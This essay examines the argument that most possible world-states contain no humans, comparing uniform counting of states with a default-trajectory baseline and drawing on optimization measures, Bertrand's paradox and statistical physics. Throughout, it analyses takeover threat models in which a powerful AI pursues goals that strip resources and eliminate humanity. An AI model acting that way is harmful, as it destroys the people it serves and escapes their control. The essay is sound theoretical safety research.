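# Uniform counting or the default trajectory: which baseline for the argument that most possible outcomes contain no humans

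## The argument from the rarity of human-containing states, and the puzzle about its baseline

One argument for expecting advanced artificial intelligence to be dangerous is that only a minute share of the possible arrangements of matter on and around the Earth include living people. So if someone builds a machine powerful enough to rearrange that matter and gives it almost any goal, the arrangement it produces will very probably have no people in it. The argument, if it works, doesn't require the machine to hate anyone.

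The argument rests on an observation by the biologist Richard Dawkins that there are "vastly more ways of being dead" than of being alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, used Dawkins's sentence as the epigraph to *Optimization* (2008). He wanted a way to measure how strongly a mind steers the world, and the argument about human survival is easiest to state in his terms.

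A *state* is a full description of how the world might be at some time, down to the position of every atom if necessary. An *outcome* is the state that a process ends in. The *state space* is the set of all states under consideration, and the *survival region* is the set of those states that contain living humans.

To call that region small, one needs a rule that assigns sizes to sets of states, which mathematicians call a *measure*. With finitely many states, the simplest rule is to count them, so 50 states out of 1,000 take up a twentieth of the space. For continuous quantities such as temperature, volume replaces counting. A *uniform measure* gives every state, or every equal volume, the same weight. Other measures are also legitimate. For example, weighting the totals of two dice by how often they come up gives a total of 7 six times the weight of a total of 2, while a uniform measure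 would weight all eleven totals equally.

### Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky's recipe takes two inputs: a measure on the state space, and a ranking of the states from worst to best according to the preferences of the process under study. That process might be a person, a chess program or natural selection. Take the outcome it reached and collect every state that ranks at least as high. Divide the size of that collection by the size of the whole space. The resulting fraction, *p*, is the chance that a random draw would have done at least as well. Then take the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal:

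bits of optimization = log₂(1/*p*)

Suppose there are 1,000,000 states and a system reaches the 1,000th best. Then *p* is 1,000/1,000,000, or one in a thousand, and the system has exerted log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of optimization. Each extra bit halves the number of states at least as good as the one reached, so reaching the single best state would take about 20 bits.

Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives an example with eight equally likely states in a strict order, where reaching the best state counts as three bits of optimization and reaching the second best counts as two. Altair also allows ties. If someone flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible, the three sequences with exactly two heads rank equally, and only the sequence of three heads beats them. Four of the eight sequences are therefore at least as good as any of the tied ones, so getting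 a tied sequence counts as one bit. Ties matter here because a goal usually leaves most of the world's details open, so many states rank equally.

The measure uses a logarithm because the probabilities involved are extremely small. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Someone who tried a new random arrangement of those atoms at every physically distinguishable instant would wait many times the age of the universe to get even a wheeled wagon. Nobody can compute the number of bits in a Corolla, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He offers the measure as an ideal that rougher estimates can approximate, much as people use expected utility without calculating it exactly.

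### Two baselines in one definition

The recipe gives the improbability of doing so well but doesn't specify what that improbability is relative to. In a follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky gives two answers. He first describes the figure as roughly how unlikely "a random selection from the space" would be to produce something the process ranks just as highly. He then describes it as how improbable the event is "in the absence of optimization", relative to a prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities.

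The two descriptions agree if a world without the optimizer behaves like a random draw from the state space. Gas molecules in a sealed box may come close to that, but the Earth doesn't. The *default trajectory* is the course the world would take if the system in question were absent or did nothing. Nobody knows that course in detail, so we use the *default distribution*, the probabilities of outcomes along that trajectory given what we know of the present. A *baseline* is whatever measure, distribution or state we compare an outcome with. Yudkowsky's first phrase suggests a uniform measure as the baseline, and his second suggests a default distribution.

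The two baselines can give very different results. In the earlier example, a system lands in the best 1,000 of a million states, so by the uniform count it exerted about 10 bits. But if the world, left alone, would have ended up among those 1,000 states half the time, the system exerted only one bit against the default distribution. Or suppose a machine's only goal is to keep the Moon in orbit. Hardly any arrangements of the solar system's atoms include a Moon in orbit around an Earth, so by the uniform count the machine achieves a great deal. By the default distribution it achieves almost nothing, since the Moon would have stayed in orbit anyway.

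Altair asks, "the optimization is surprising, with respect to what expectation?" He imagines a rocket that carries samples home from a distant planet. An observer who knows nothing might spread probability evenly over the volume of space containing both planets, and would find the samples' arrival on Earth astonishing. Another observer knows how much energy the fuel will release and gives equal weight only to the outcomes that release that much. A third also knows the launch point and considers only the orbits that pass through it. The more an observer assumes about the system, the less surprising the arrival is, and the fewer bits of optimization it counts as. On this view, equal weights express total ignorance, and Altair thinks there is often no single objective choice of baseline. Some later formal work, such as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), includes a default distribution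 from the start.

The argument about human survival depends much more on the choice of baseline than a comparison of two chess programs does. For the comparison, it is enough to pick a baseline and state it.

### The argument in steps

Writers usually give the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Few states contain humans. The survival region takes up a minute fraction of the state space.
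2. A strong optimizer brings the world into a small set of states, and its target determines which set.
3. Almost no target mentions humans, so for almost any target the favoured states are no more likely than other states to contain them.
4. Therefore a strong optimizer with almost any target will bring about a state without humans.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, gives the fullest defence of premise 1. It concerns "prepotent" AI, meaning a system that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has so far, and that no group of humans could stop or reverse. Critch and Krueger point out that human bodies need oxygen in the air, liquid water, complex digestible food, an absence of many noxious compounds, and tolerable radiation, air pressure and temperature. Machines can already work on the sea floor,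 in space and on Mars. Each added requirement shrinks the set of states in which humans could survive. To use invented numbers, if each of the seven conditions held over a tenth of its possible range, and they all varied independently, one state in ten million would satisfy them all.

Critch and Krueger's conclusion is slightly more guarded than step 4. They claim that "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity" and infer that a prepotent system, deployed without any effort to make it safe, would probably bring about one of those states. They add that the chance depends on which systems people are likely to build, and that safety work can change this.

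Premise 2 uses Yudkowsky's measure. A system that exerts 100 bits has put the world into a set that takes up about one part in 10³⁰ of the space. An observer who knows the target may be able to predict that set without predicting anything else. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory is far easier to foresee than its moves or the final position. A more recent version, *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* on the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, applies the same reasoning to the whole world. It argues that a superintelligence pushes continually toward the state it prefers and overcomes whatever is in the way. If that state, "like most possible configurations of atoms", involves no humans, then human life eventually dies out.

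Premise 3 assumes, without stating it, that the goal is an *independent target*, meaning a goal whose preferred states are statistically unrelated to whether humans are present. If a goal doesn't mention humans, independence is plausible but not guaranteed, because the goal can still favour states with more or fewer of them. For example, a machine designed to produce as much wheat as possible might do best, for a while, with farmers.

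Some of the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe deny independence, in the pessimistic direction. Rob Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) holds that most goals that don't specifically value human welfare will favour killing all humans if there is a reliable way to do it that uses few resources, because people use resources, consist of resources, and might interfere. His companion essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), imagines drawing a random plan from the space of all writable plans, knowing only that it would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious task such as inventing fast computer emulations of whole brains. He argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. This resembles a counting argument, but it rests on what such plans usually involve, which is gathering resources, acquiring dangerous capabilities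 and removing threats. The numbered argument above uses only the size of the survival region, so it is simpler but depends entirely on how one measures size.

### The puzzle

Suppose, very generously, that 10,000 of the 1,000,000 states in the space contain humans, and that a system has an independent target and enough power to put the world somewhere in its best 1,000 states. Because the target is independent, about one in a hundred of those 1,000 states, or roughly ten, also contain humans. If nothing favours one of the 1,000 over another, the probability that humans survive is 1 percent.

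Now take the system away and draw a state at random from the full million. Humans survive with a probability of 1 percent.

A weaker system gives the same answer. Five bits of optimization would leave 31,250 states, of which about 312, or 1 percent, contain humans. In general, let *h* be the fraction of the space that the survival region takes up and *b* the number of bits the system exerts. The target set then takes up 2⁻ᵇ of the space, and under independence its overlap with the survival region takes up *h* × 2⁻ᵇ. Dividing the overlap by the size of the target set cancels *b* and leaves *h*. In this arithmetic, then, the danger doesn't grow with the power of the system, although one would expect it to. The cancelled number, *b*, came from Premise 2, which was the only premise about what powerful systems do.

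If independence fails in Bensinger's direction, so that the favoured states contain humans less often than other states do, the chance of survival falls below *h*. The fall is very small, because *h* is already close to zero by the uniform count.

So by this count, a state drawn without optimization is as unlikely to contain humans as one drawn with it. Yet the actual world contains more than eight billion people, and nobody looks at it and concludes that it almost certainly contains none. Critch and Krueger come close to this difficulty when they grant that survivable conditions might seem easy to maintain, since they have held for as long as humans have existed. They answer that an arbitrarily generated prepotent system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. But the Earth with people on it is not an arbitrarily generated planet, and the dispute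 is about how closely an Earth remade by AI would resemble one.

Yudkowsky met a related confusion when he explained his measure to popular audiences. Someone would usually object that creationists argue the same way when they say that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit. He agreed that they wouldn't, but replied that creationists overlook natural selection, which produced rabbits by accumulating useful chance mutations over billions of years. Similarly, tomorrow's world will develop from today's through physics, biology and many human habits, which keep people around. The default distribution for tomorrow therefore gives the survival region a probability very near 1, while the uniform measure gives it one very near 0.

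Replacing the uniform baseline with the default trajectory, while holding everything else fixed, reverses the conclusion. If a target is independent of human presence under the default distribution for tomorrow, the same cancellation implies that humans will almost certainly survive, however strong the optimizer is. That result seems no easier to accept than the first, because a machine that dismantles the planet for parts would be a large departure from an ordinary day.

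The dispute then comes down to three questions. The first is whether the uniform measure is the right baseline for what a powerful system would do to a world that already has people in it. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) raises a general form of that doubt, arguing that "random" means nothing until someone describes the sampling process. The second is whether one can restate the argument so that the optimizer's strength matters again, perhaps by comparing the outcome with the present world, or by counting only the states the system could actually bring about. The third is whether the argument proves too much. Many forceful processes whose targets don't include human survival are already running, and an argument that would have predicted extinction from all of them can't be right as it stands.

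## The case for counting every state equally

A defender of the uniform count can concede that it forecasts tomorrow badly, but argue that it becomes informative once a sufficiently powerful machine exists, because the final state of the world would then no longer depend on today's. People who argue that most possible outcomes contain no humans seldom state this defence in full, though their versions of the argument contain most of its steps.

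### Human fragility

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger call their version the Human Fragility Argument. They define prepotent AI as both "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". To meet the first condition, a system must match humanity's whole impact on the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. To meet the second, it must transform the Earth in a way that people couldn't halt or reverse even if everyone alive suddenly agreed to try. Changing the character of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it, so people might still have some influence over what it looks like.

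The definition includes neither goals nor intelligence. A system might qualify by out-inventing the world's scientists and engineers, by persuading nations to give up their resources, or by copying itself too fast for anyone to intervene, as a virus can destroy a much larger organism by taking its cells apart to make more virus.

Critch and Krueger open their argument by counting states, claiming that most potential future Earths would be unsurvivable. A prepotent AI, by definition, would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity couldn't stop it. They compare the transformed Earth to an arbitrarily generated planet, which treats it as a random draw from all possible Earths. Requiring a change that large doesn't justify this, since the human population has grown greatly while humanity has been transforming the planet.

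The second condition matters more to the argument. Critch and Krueger allow that the early changes might be harmless, but they expect changes that compound over time to break one of the many conditions that human bodies need. When human industry threatens such a condition, people can notice and change course, which they couldn't do with a prepotent system. As an illustration, if unchecked change had a 5 percent chance per decade of permanently breaking some condition, the chance that humans were still alive after 500 years would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. This calculation doesn't count states, but it points to a role for counting them, since today's conditions matter less the longer the change runs uncorrected.

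### Thermodynamics and death rays

Defenders of the argument in online forums sometimes describe it as thermodynamic. They say that hoping a powerful machine with arbitrary values will happen to spare people is like hoping to run an engine on nothing but the heat of the surrounding air. It is physically possible for the air's molecules to all push the same way, but the arrangements in which they do are so rare that nobody will ever see one.

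Other forum users find the comparison absurdly overconfident, since the laws of thermodynamics have overwhelming evidence behind them and the argument about AI doesn't. The mechanisms differ too. Physicists give equal weight to the possible arrangements of a gas because an isolated gas, left for long enough, loses nearly all trace of how it started. The Earth isn't isolated, and sunlight keeps it far from equilibrium. Heat also spreads a system over its most numerous states, while an optimizer pushes the world into a few states, though in both cases the starting arrangement stops mattering.

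The forum essay *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* compares a superintelligence to a beam weapon. An engineer has to destroy Jupiter by striking a crystal, which fires a beam from a cavern on Earth up through a long tunnel. The beam's power grows explosively as the engineer strikes harder, but its direction also changes in ways that nobody fully understands. After tests at low power, the engineer can predict the direction at the next setting with 97 percent confidence. At full power, the remaining error makes the beam graze the tunnel wall, and the Earth explodes. Better shielding fails, the emergency shut-off is too slow, and a narrower beam still touches the wall. A weak beam is safe but leaves Jupiter intact. The essay's moral is that a superintelligence would kill everyone by accident unless its makers aimed it perfectly, whether or not it "wants" anything. The essay concedes that the story does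 not prove the analogy valid.

In this story the danger grows with power, whereas power cancelled out in the simple arithmetic of independent targets. The story begins with an intact Earth that would stay intact if nobody fired, so its baseline is the default trajectory. Extra power matters here because it lets a small error destroy more of what would otherwise have survived. The analogy therefore conveys the worry well but lends little support to the uniform count.

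### The efficiency claim

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue mainly from efficiency. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the book's online resource, argues that happy, healthy, free people are "not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". The page responds to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who hoped that a machine that valued simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things.

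Yudkowsky and Soares replace simplicity with symmetry to make the reasoning easier to inspect. A capable machine that valued symmetry could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical, even though human bodies are already symmetrical. It could also build better wheel factories than humans, who make a lot of car wheels. Even a machine that specifically valued human symmetry would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies with few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs similarly bred chickens that laid faster and kept them packed together. If someone learned to make beef and milk directly, there would be far fewer cows.

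A companion page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, adds that a chess program now plays better alone than with a human partner. It also makes an explicit counting argument, that AI builds a flourishing human civilization in far fewer scenarios than it does something else.

The efficiency claim concerns only the outcomes the machine ranks highest, so it doesn't depend on counting outcomes. Suppose the world consists of 100 units of matter, humans need 10 of them to survive, and a machine's objective is to turn as much matter as possible into some product. If it converts 60 units, people may or may not survive, but if it converts more than 90, they can't. The argument depends on the machine's strength but doesn't require choosing a measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a related result for a world of limited resources, where people care about several attributes and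 the machine's objective includes only some of them. Under certain conditions, a machine that optimizes any fixed objective of this kind eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, whatever state the world started in.

The example of the 100 units assumes that people use up something the machine always wants more of, and there is a dispute about how much a machine would have to give up to spare them. The cloned humans in storage are alive, so that outcome is in the survival region, but much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say concerns a smaller region, in which people are free and doing well.

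### Random actions and random goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the best formal answer to why optimization should be dangerous if a random state lacks humans anyway. The answer depends on whether the actions or the objective are random. Imagine a humanoid robot that runs on an untrained neural network and so moves its joints at random. It falls over and lies there. Then imagine a superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly and maximizes a score that an untrained network assigns to camera images. It will do everything it can to produce high-scoring images, and a world arranged to produce them may look nothing like ours.

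The paper's model has a designer, whose preferences give every outcome a true reward between −1 and 1, and an agent, which maximizes a proxy for that reward. Marklund and colleagues define two benchmarks. The *contemporary value* is the best expected reward from any course of action chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. They think of it as roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The *primordial value* is the best expected reward from choosing a goal without such information and then having a fully informed agent maximize it. In the cases that interest them, nearly all outcomes have a reward close to zero, and the primordial value is also close to zero, while the contemporary value is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two values.

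One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing, the utility company keeps what it has today. If it acts at random, it may cause minor problems, but it would need real competence even to write a change the engineers would accept.

The default trajectory is a good guide to the results of random actions, but a poor one when a very capable agent pursues a random goal. In that case, something like the uniform count may be about right. Marklund and colleagues support the gap between their benchmarks with informal examples such as the robot, rather than deriving it from facts about the real world. Under their conditions, they prove that almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. They also prove that limiting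 the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces something valuable. This result is more hopeful than the death-ray story, in which the safe setting was useless.

They measure the required information in bits, as the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, which is how much one would learn about either by learning the other. A designer who sends the agent a *k*-bit message can create at most *k* bits of mutual information.

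One can interpret the size of the survival region in a similar way. Suppose a designer can choose among 2ᵏ goals, and that each goal, pursued to the end, has a probability *h* of producing a world with humans. The chance that at least one of the goals would produce such a world is at most 2ᵏ × *h*. If *h* is one in ten million, a designer with ten bits of choice (*k* = 10) has at most about a one in ten thousand chance of having a goal on the list that would. For the list to contain one such goal on average, the designer needs log₂(1/*h*) bits, or about 23. A small *h* can therefore be read as a measure of how much a goal has to specify to pick out worlds with people in them, rather than as a forecast.

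But 23 bits is only about three characters of ordinary computer text. The true *h* may be vastly smaller than this invented one, but the number of bits needed would still depend on the terms in which a designer can state the goal. On another page of their resource, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a goal could in principle refer to humanity and what people are trying to do, without listing everything that people need. They doubt that today's training methods could instil such a goal reliably. They also think a goal that refers only roughly to humans could go badly wrong. For instance, a machine might count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

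### Losing the starting point

The argument still needs a reason why the billions of people alive today shouldn't count as evidence about the final state, and the essay *The ground of optimization* supplies one. It considers a short program that computes the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone replaces the current guess with any other number while the program is running, the program will still return the same answer, given enough time. Similarly, if a prankster removes some of the walls a team of builders has put up, the builders put them back. The essay defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move to a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way.

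The program's first guess gives no extra information about its final answer. If a machine had that kind of control over the whole Earth, the current population would be part of the first guess. People's current existence would protect them only if the machine's target referred to them or if keeping them were useful. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the efficiency claim as a reason to think keeping them would not be useful.

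This also brings the machine's power back into the arithmetic. Let *d* be the probability that humans survive by default, and *h* the probability that they survive if the target alone fixes the outcome. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the influence that the starting state still has. Then, very crudely:

chance of survival = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

When *d* is close to 1 and *h* is close to 0, the chance of survival is roughly *w*. If the machine is weak, *w* stays near 1, so the default trajectory is the right baseline, but an overwhelming advantage for the machine pushes *w* toward 0.

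The reply shows only that "humans are here already" is a weak defence against a strong enough optimizer. It doesn't show that *h* is small. Once the starting state no longer affects the outcome, the outcome depends on the targets people actually give to machines, and the uniform count matches this only if those targets are spread evenly over the states. Critics of the uniform measure deny that they are.

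### Partial control

The reply works only if the machine controls nearly everything that affects human survival. *The ground of optimization* points out that every basin of attraction has an edge, beyond which the system no longer returns to its target. The builders can replace a few walls, but they can't recover if someone scrambles all the atoms on the site, including their own. If a machine's owners can unplug it, a small disturbance is enough to push it past that edge. Critch and Krueger rule this out by defining a prepotent system as unstoppable.

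There are also limits on what a machine can control without detailed knowledge. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, the physicists Touchette and Lloyd prove that each bit a controller learns by observing a system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy, or uncertainty about the system's state, than it could have removed without observing. For example, if a switch is equally likely to be on or off, a controller that can only flip it or leave it can't make its state more predictable without looking, but can always turn it off after looking. Chaotic systems are harder to control because small differences in them keep growing. If every available action leaves the system chaotic, a controller that doesn't observe it only adds a disturbance, and one that does has to keep gathering information at least as fast as the uncertainty grows. To decide the final position of everything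 on Earth, a machine might therefore need an enormous flow of measurements.

It might need far less information to decide whether humans survive. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller doesn't need the information if it can use actions that force many starting states into the same end state. For example, someone who poisons a pond doesn't need to know where the fish are to kill them.

Human fragility also means that a machine needs less control to be dangerous. In the earlier invented example, survival depends on seven independent conditions, each of which holds over a tenth of its possible range. If a machine resets one of them, such as the composition of the air, with no regard for humans, people have a one in ten chance of surviving. If it resets two, the chance is one in a hundred. It would have to reset all seven to bring the chance down to the uniform count's one in ten million.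 Partial control therefore doesn't justify the extreme figure, but the danger can still be serious. If the machine controls none of the seven, survival depends on the default trajectory.

### Goals that cover little of the world

The reply also works only if the machine's goal covers the whole world, and many goals don't. A machine whose goal is to win a particular chess game, or to keep one warehouse at 4°C, ranks states only by what happens on the board or in the warehouse. It ranks no composition of the atmosphere above another. Unless its methods have side effects, the atmosphere will develop as it would have without the machine, and the fraction of possible atmospheres that people can breathe is irrelevant.

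Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, argue that the side effects would be severe. They model a universe of separate regions and an agent that cares about some of them. The agent can spend resources from one region in another. Suppose that taking resources from the human region yields at least as many resources as it uses, and that having them lets the agent do better elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy takes something from the human region, even if the agent doesn't care what happens there. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the human region but stands to gain more elsewhere.

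The theorem guarantees only at least one action that yields new resources, which could be as little as picking an apple. The toy example gives a stronger result. Each region is a string of *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except the human one, to which it is indifferent. If the other regions start with at least *m* zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the human region's bits.

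The result depends on how much the agent has left to do in the other regions. If they contained only three zeros, the agent could burn three bits of the human region, fix the zeros and stop, though nothing in its goal would keep it from burning the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is practically omniscient and that real regions don't have sharp boundaries. Still, they think the biosphere holds so much energy that a powerful machine with no preferences about humans would probably find it worth stripping.

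Their model is one of two that Thorstad singles out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, which sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more general objection. Power may well help an agent achieve a goal, but the agent won't necessarily seek it, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. To show that the usefulness of power leads to catastrophe, one has to show that the machine would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goal. For a machine whose task concerns one warehouse, the case for danger depends on what else it cares about and what it would gain by acting beyond the warehouse, and the size of the survival region is no evidence about either.

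## Whether there is one correct way to count states

A uniform measure favours no state over another, but it still depends on a choice of what counts as one state, or as an equal volume. Different choices give different fractions of outcomes without humans. Mathematicians have known this about probability since the nineteenth century. Defenders of the uniform count sometimes appeal to the standard way physicists measure sets of states, but physicists don't use that measure the way the argument about human survival does.

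### Bertrand's chords

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that philosophers still argue about. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random, what is the chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

Suppose the circle has a radius of 1. A chord whose midpoint lies at a distance *d* from the centre has a length of 2√(1 − *d*²), and the triangle's sides have a length of √3, so the chord is longer than a side exactly when *d* is less than 1/2. Nobody disputes the geometry. But there are at least three natural ways to draw a chord at random:

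- Pick two points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one of its corners sits at the first point. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the far arc. The chance is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a point on that radius, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The chance is 1/2.
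- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

The first method spreads probability evenly over angles, the second over distances from the centre, and the third over areas. A spread that is even over one of these is uneven over the others. For example, the second method is as likely to put the midpoint in the innermost tenth of the radius as in the outermost tenth, although the outer band has nineteen times the area.

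All three answers follow the *principle of indifference*, which says that if we know no reason to expect one alternative rather than another, we should give them equal probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) says the rule works well in simple cases, such as a prize behind one of three doors, but also describes a case where it fails just as it does for Bertrand's chords. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot depends on how we describe the cubes: it is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if we spread it over face areas, and 1/8 if we spread it over volumes.

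Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that dice and coins cause no such trouble, because their physical set-up fixes the probabilities. People cut dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. The cube factory has no known mechanism of that sort, so the rule can assign probabilities only from the way the problem is described.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem get the same answer. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer shouldn't depend on either, and derived 1/2. Throwing straws at a circle from far away gives roughly the same result. But choosing the endpoints by spinning a pointer twice gives 1/3, and that procedure has its own symmetries. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that there are exactly two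 strategies for resolving the paradox, and that the main attempts at them fail.

Even where the cases on some list do seem to be equally likely in nature, only experiments can show which list it is. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two boxes. If we count them as separate individuals, there are four cases, and the particles share a box in two of them, so the chance of sharing is 1/2. If all that matters is how many particles are in each box, there are three cases, and the chance is 2/3. If no two particles can share a box, there is one case and the chance is 0. Photons follow the second rule and electrons the third. No known particles follow the first rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although it is the one most people would have guessed.

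### Outcomes by the atom and by the head

The argument that few possible states contain humans depends on counting arrangements of atoms. Other equally impartial ways of listing the same outcomes give very different chances of extinction.

| What gets equal weight | Chance that no humans are left |
|---|---|
| Every arrangement of the Earth's atoms | Almost 1 |
| "Some humans" and "no humans" | 1/2 |
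| Every number of humans from 0 to 10 billion | About 1 in 10 billion |
| Every list of which of today's 8 billion people survive | 1 in 2 to the power of 8 billion |

A forum user once based an argument on the third row. It held that we can't predict what happens after a transformative AI arrives, so no particular number of survivors deserves special weight, and the chance of exactly zero is therefore tiny. The same user called this a bad argument and asked how it differed in structure from the usual argument that most possible outcomes contain no humans.

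Describing a world by its atoms is arguably more basic than describing it by its number of survivors. The arrangement of atoms fixes the number of survivors, but nearly everything about the atoms could differ without changing that number. Grouping together all the worlds with 4,127,306,551 people therefore looks artificial.

That may rule out the last three rows, but it doesn't settle how to measure quantities that vary continuously. In the case for human fragility, survival depends on a list of conditions that each hold over a small part of their possible range. Drinking water, for example, usually has a pH between about 6.5 and 8.5, on a scale that ordinarily runs from 0 to 14, so an even spread over pH gives that band a seventh of the range. But pH is a logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions, and an even spread over the concentration itself gives the same band about three parts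 in ten million. Both measures are valid, and a chemist might use both.

### The argument about legs

The 2026 forum post on counting arguments starts from Bertrand's chords and holds that "random" means nothing until someone describes the sampling process. It discusses the goals a machine might have rather than the states the world might be in, but the difficulty is the same. The post compares choosing a description to choosing a map projection. Just as Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, friendly goals may look common or rare depending on how one describes the space of possible minds.

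A critic in the discussion replied that this only moves the problem from counting minds to choosing how to weight them. The critic said that almost none of the many ways to spread one's uncertainty over minds give a large share to minds that value human happiness, and that making such minds common requires putting a lot of very specific information into the weighting. The author answered that this was another counting argument, applied to weightings instead of minds, and had the same weakness.

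The critic then gave the example of a conventional neural network with a quadrillion layers. Some of the possible settings of its parameters would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly. The author agreed that this was a more reasonable place to start, and answered with a parallel from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. By the critic's reasoning, we should be astonished to meet a clever animal with legs. But evolution doesn't draw genomes at random, and it has produced legs repeatedly. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution produces legs.

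The example shows that a property can be extremely rare by a reasonable count and still be normal among the things that exist. It doesn't show that training will make sparing humans normal among machines, because legs help an animal to survive and breed, whereas sparing humans might not help a machine to score well in training.

The critic's own estimates, offered as the first numbers that came to mind, support the same point. The critic put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but at around 20 percent if the network had first learned from human text, and at perhaps 50 percent after further training. The critic concluded that counting provides some information, but that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the distribution. The author largely agreed, and added that a count deserves less weight the further it is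 from how people train these systems. By then they disagreed mainly about whether anyone should put a number on the result. The author preferred not to, and the critic replied that anyone who would accept a bet at good enough odds already has a number.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is harsher, blaming the principle of indifference and calling it invalid in general. It also offers a parody about networks that memorize their training data. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens counting arguments to creationism, as Yudkowsky's audiences also did.

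Still, the critic was right that if we accept the atomic description and use any weighting that varies gently from one arrangement to the next, the region where humans survive stays tiny. A weighting that makes humans likely has to favour that region by an astronomically large factor. Being this specific is not in itself an objection to a weighting, because the history of the world is specific too, and statistical physics has a standard way to take that history into account.

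### What physicists measure

The *microstate* of a gas of *n* molecules in a box gives the exact position and momentum of every molecule. Each position takes three numbers and each momentum takes three more, so a microstate is a list of 6*n* numbers, or a single point in a 6*n*-dimensional space that physicists call *phase space*. Phase space is a state space in the sense used so far, and a microstate is a state.

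A *macrostate* describes the gas by properties that people can measure at their own scale, such as temperature and pressure. Swapping two molecules changes the microstate but leaves the macrostate alone, so each macrostate covers a whole region of phase space. The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected the volume *V* of that region with *entropy*, a quantity that engineers had already been working out from heat and temperature:

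*S* = *k* log *V*

Here *S* is the entropy, the logarithm is natural, and *k*, now called Boltzmann's constant, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Because *k* is so small, an ordinary difference in entropy means an enormous ratio of volumes. Melting a little less than a gram of ice raises its entropy by 1 joule per kelvin. If two macrostates differ by that amount, the ratio of their volumes is *e* raised to the power 1/*k*, or about *e* to the power 7 × 10²², a number with about 3 × 10²² digits.

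These ratios explain why a box of gas ends up evenly mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*, a gas has many more ways to be uniform in temperature and pressure than to be uneven, so almost all of phase space corresponds to *equilibrium*, the condition in which nothing visible changes any more. The same ratios make premise 1 of the survival argument look very likely, because living bodies are far from equilibrium and so states that contain them must take up little of phase space.

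Most of the volume of phase space has little to do with people. By a rough calculation, turning every human body on Earth into ash and gas would raise the entropy of the surroundings by about 2 × 10¹⁶ joules per kelvin. Warming the oceans by a hundred-thousandth of a degree would raise it by about ten times as much. So an Earth with everyone alive and very slightly warmer seas takes up vastly more phase space than an Earth with no people and unchanged seas. Holding the total energy fixed, as physicists do for an isolated system, would avoid this comparison, but the Earth constantly gains and loses energy.

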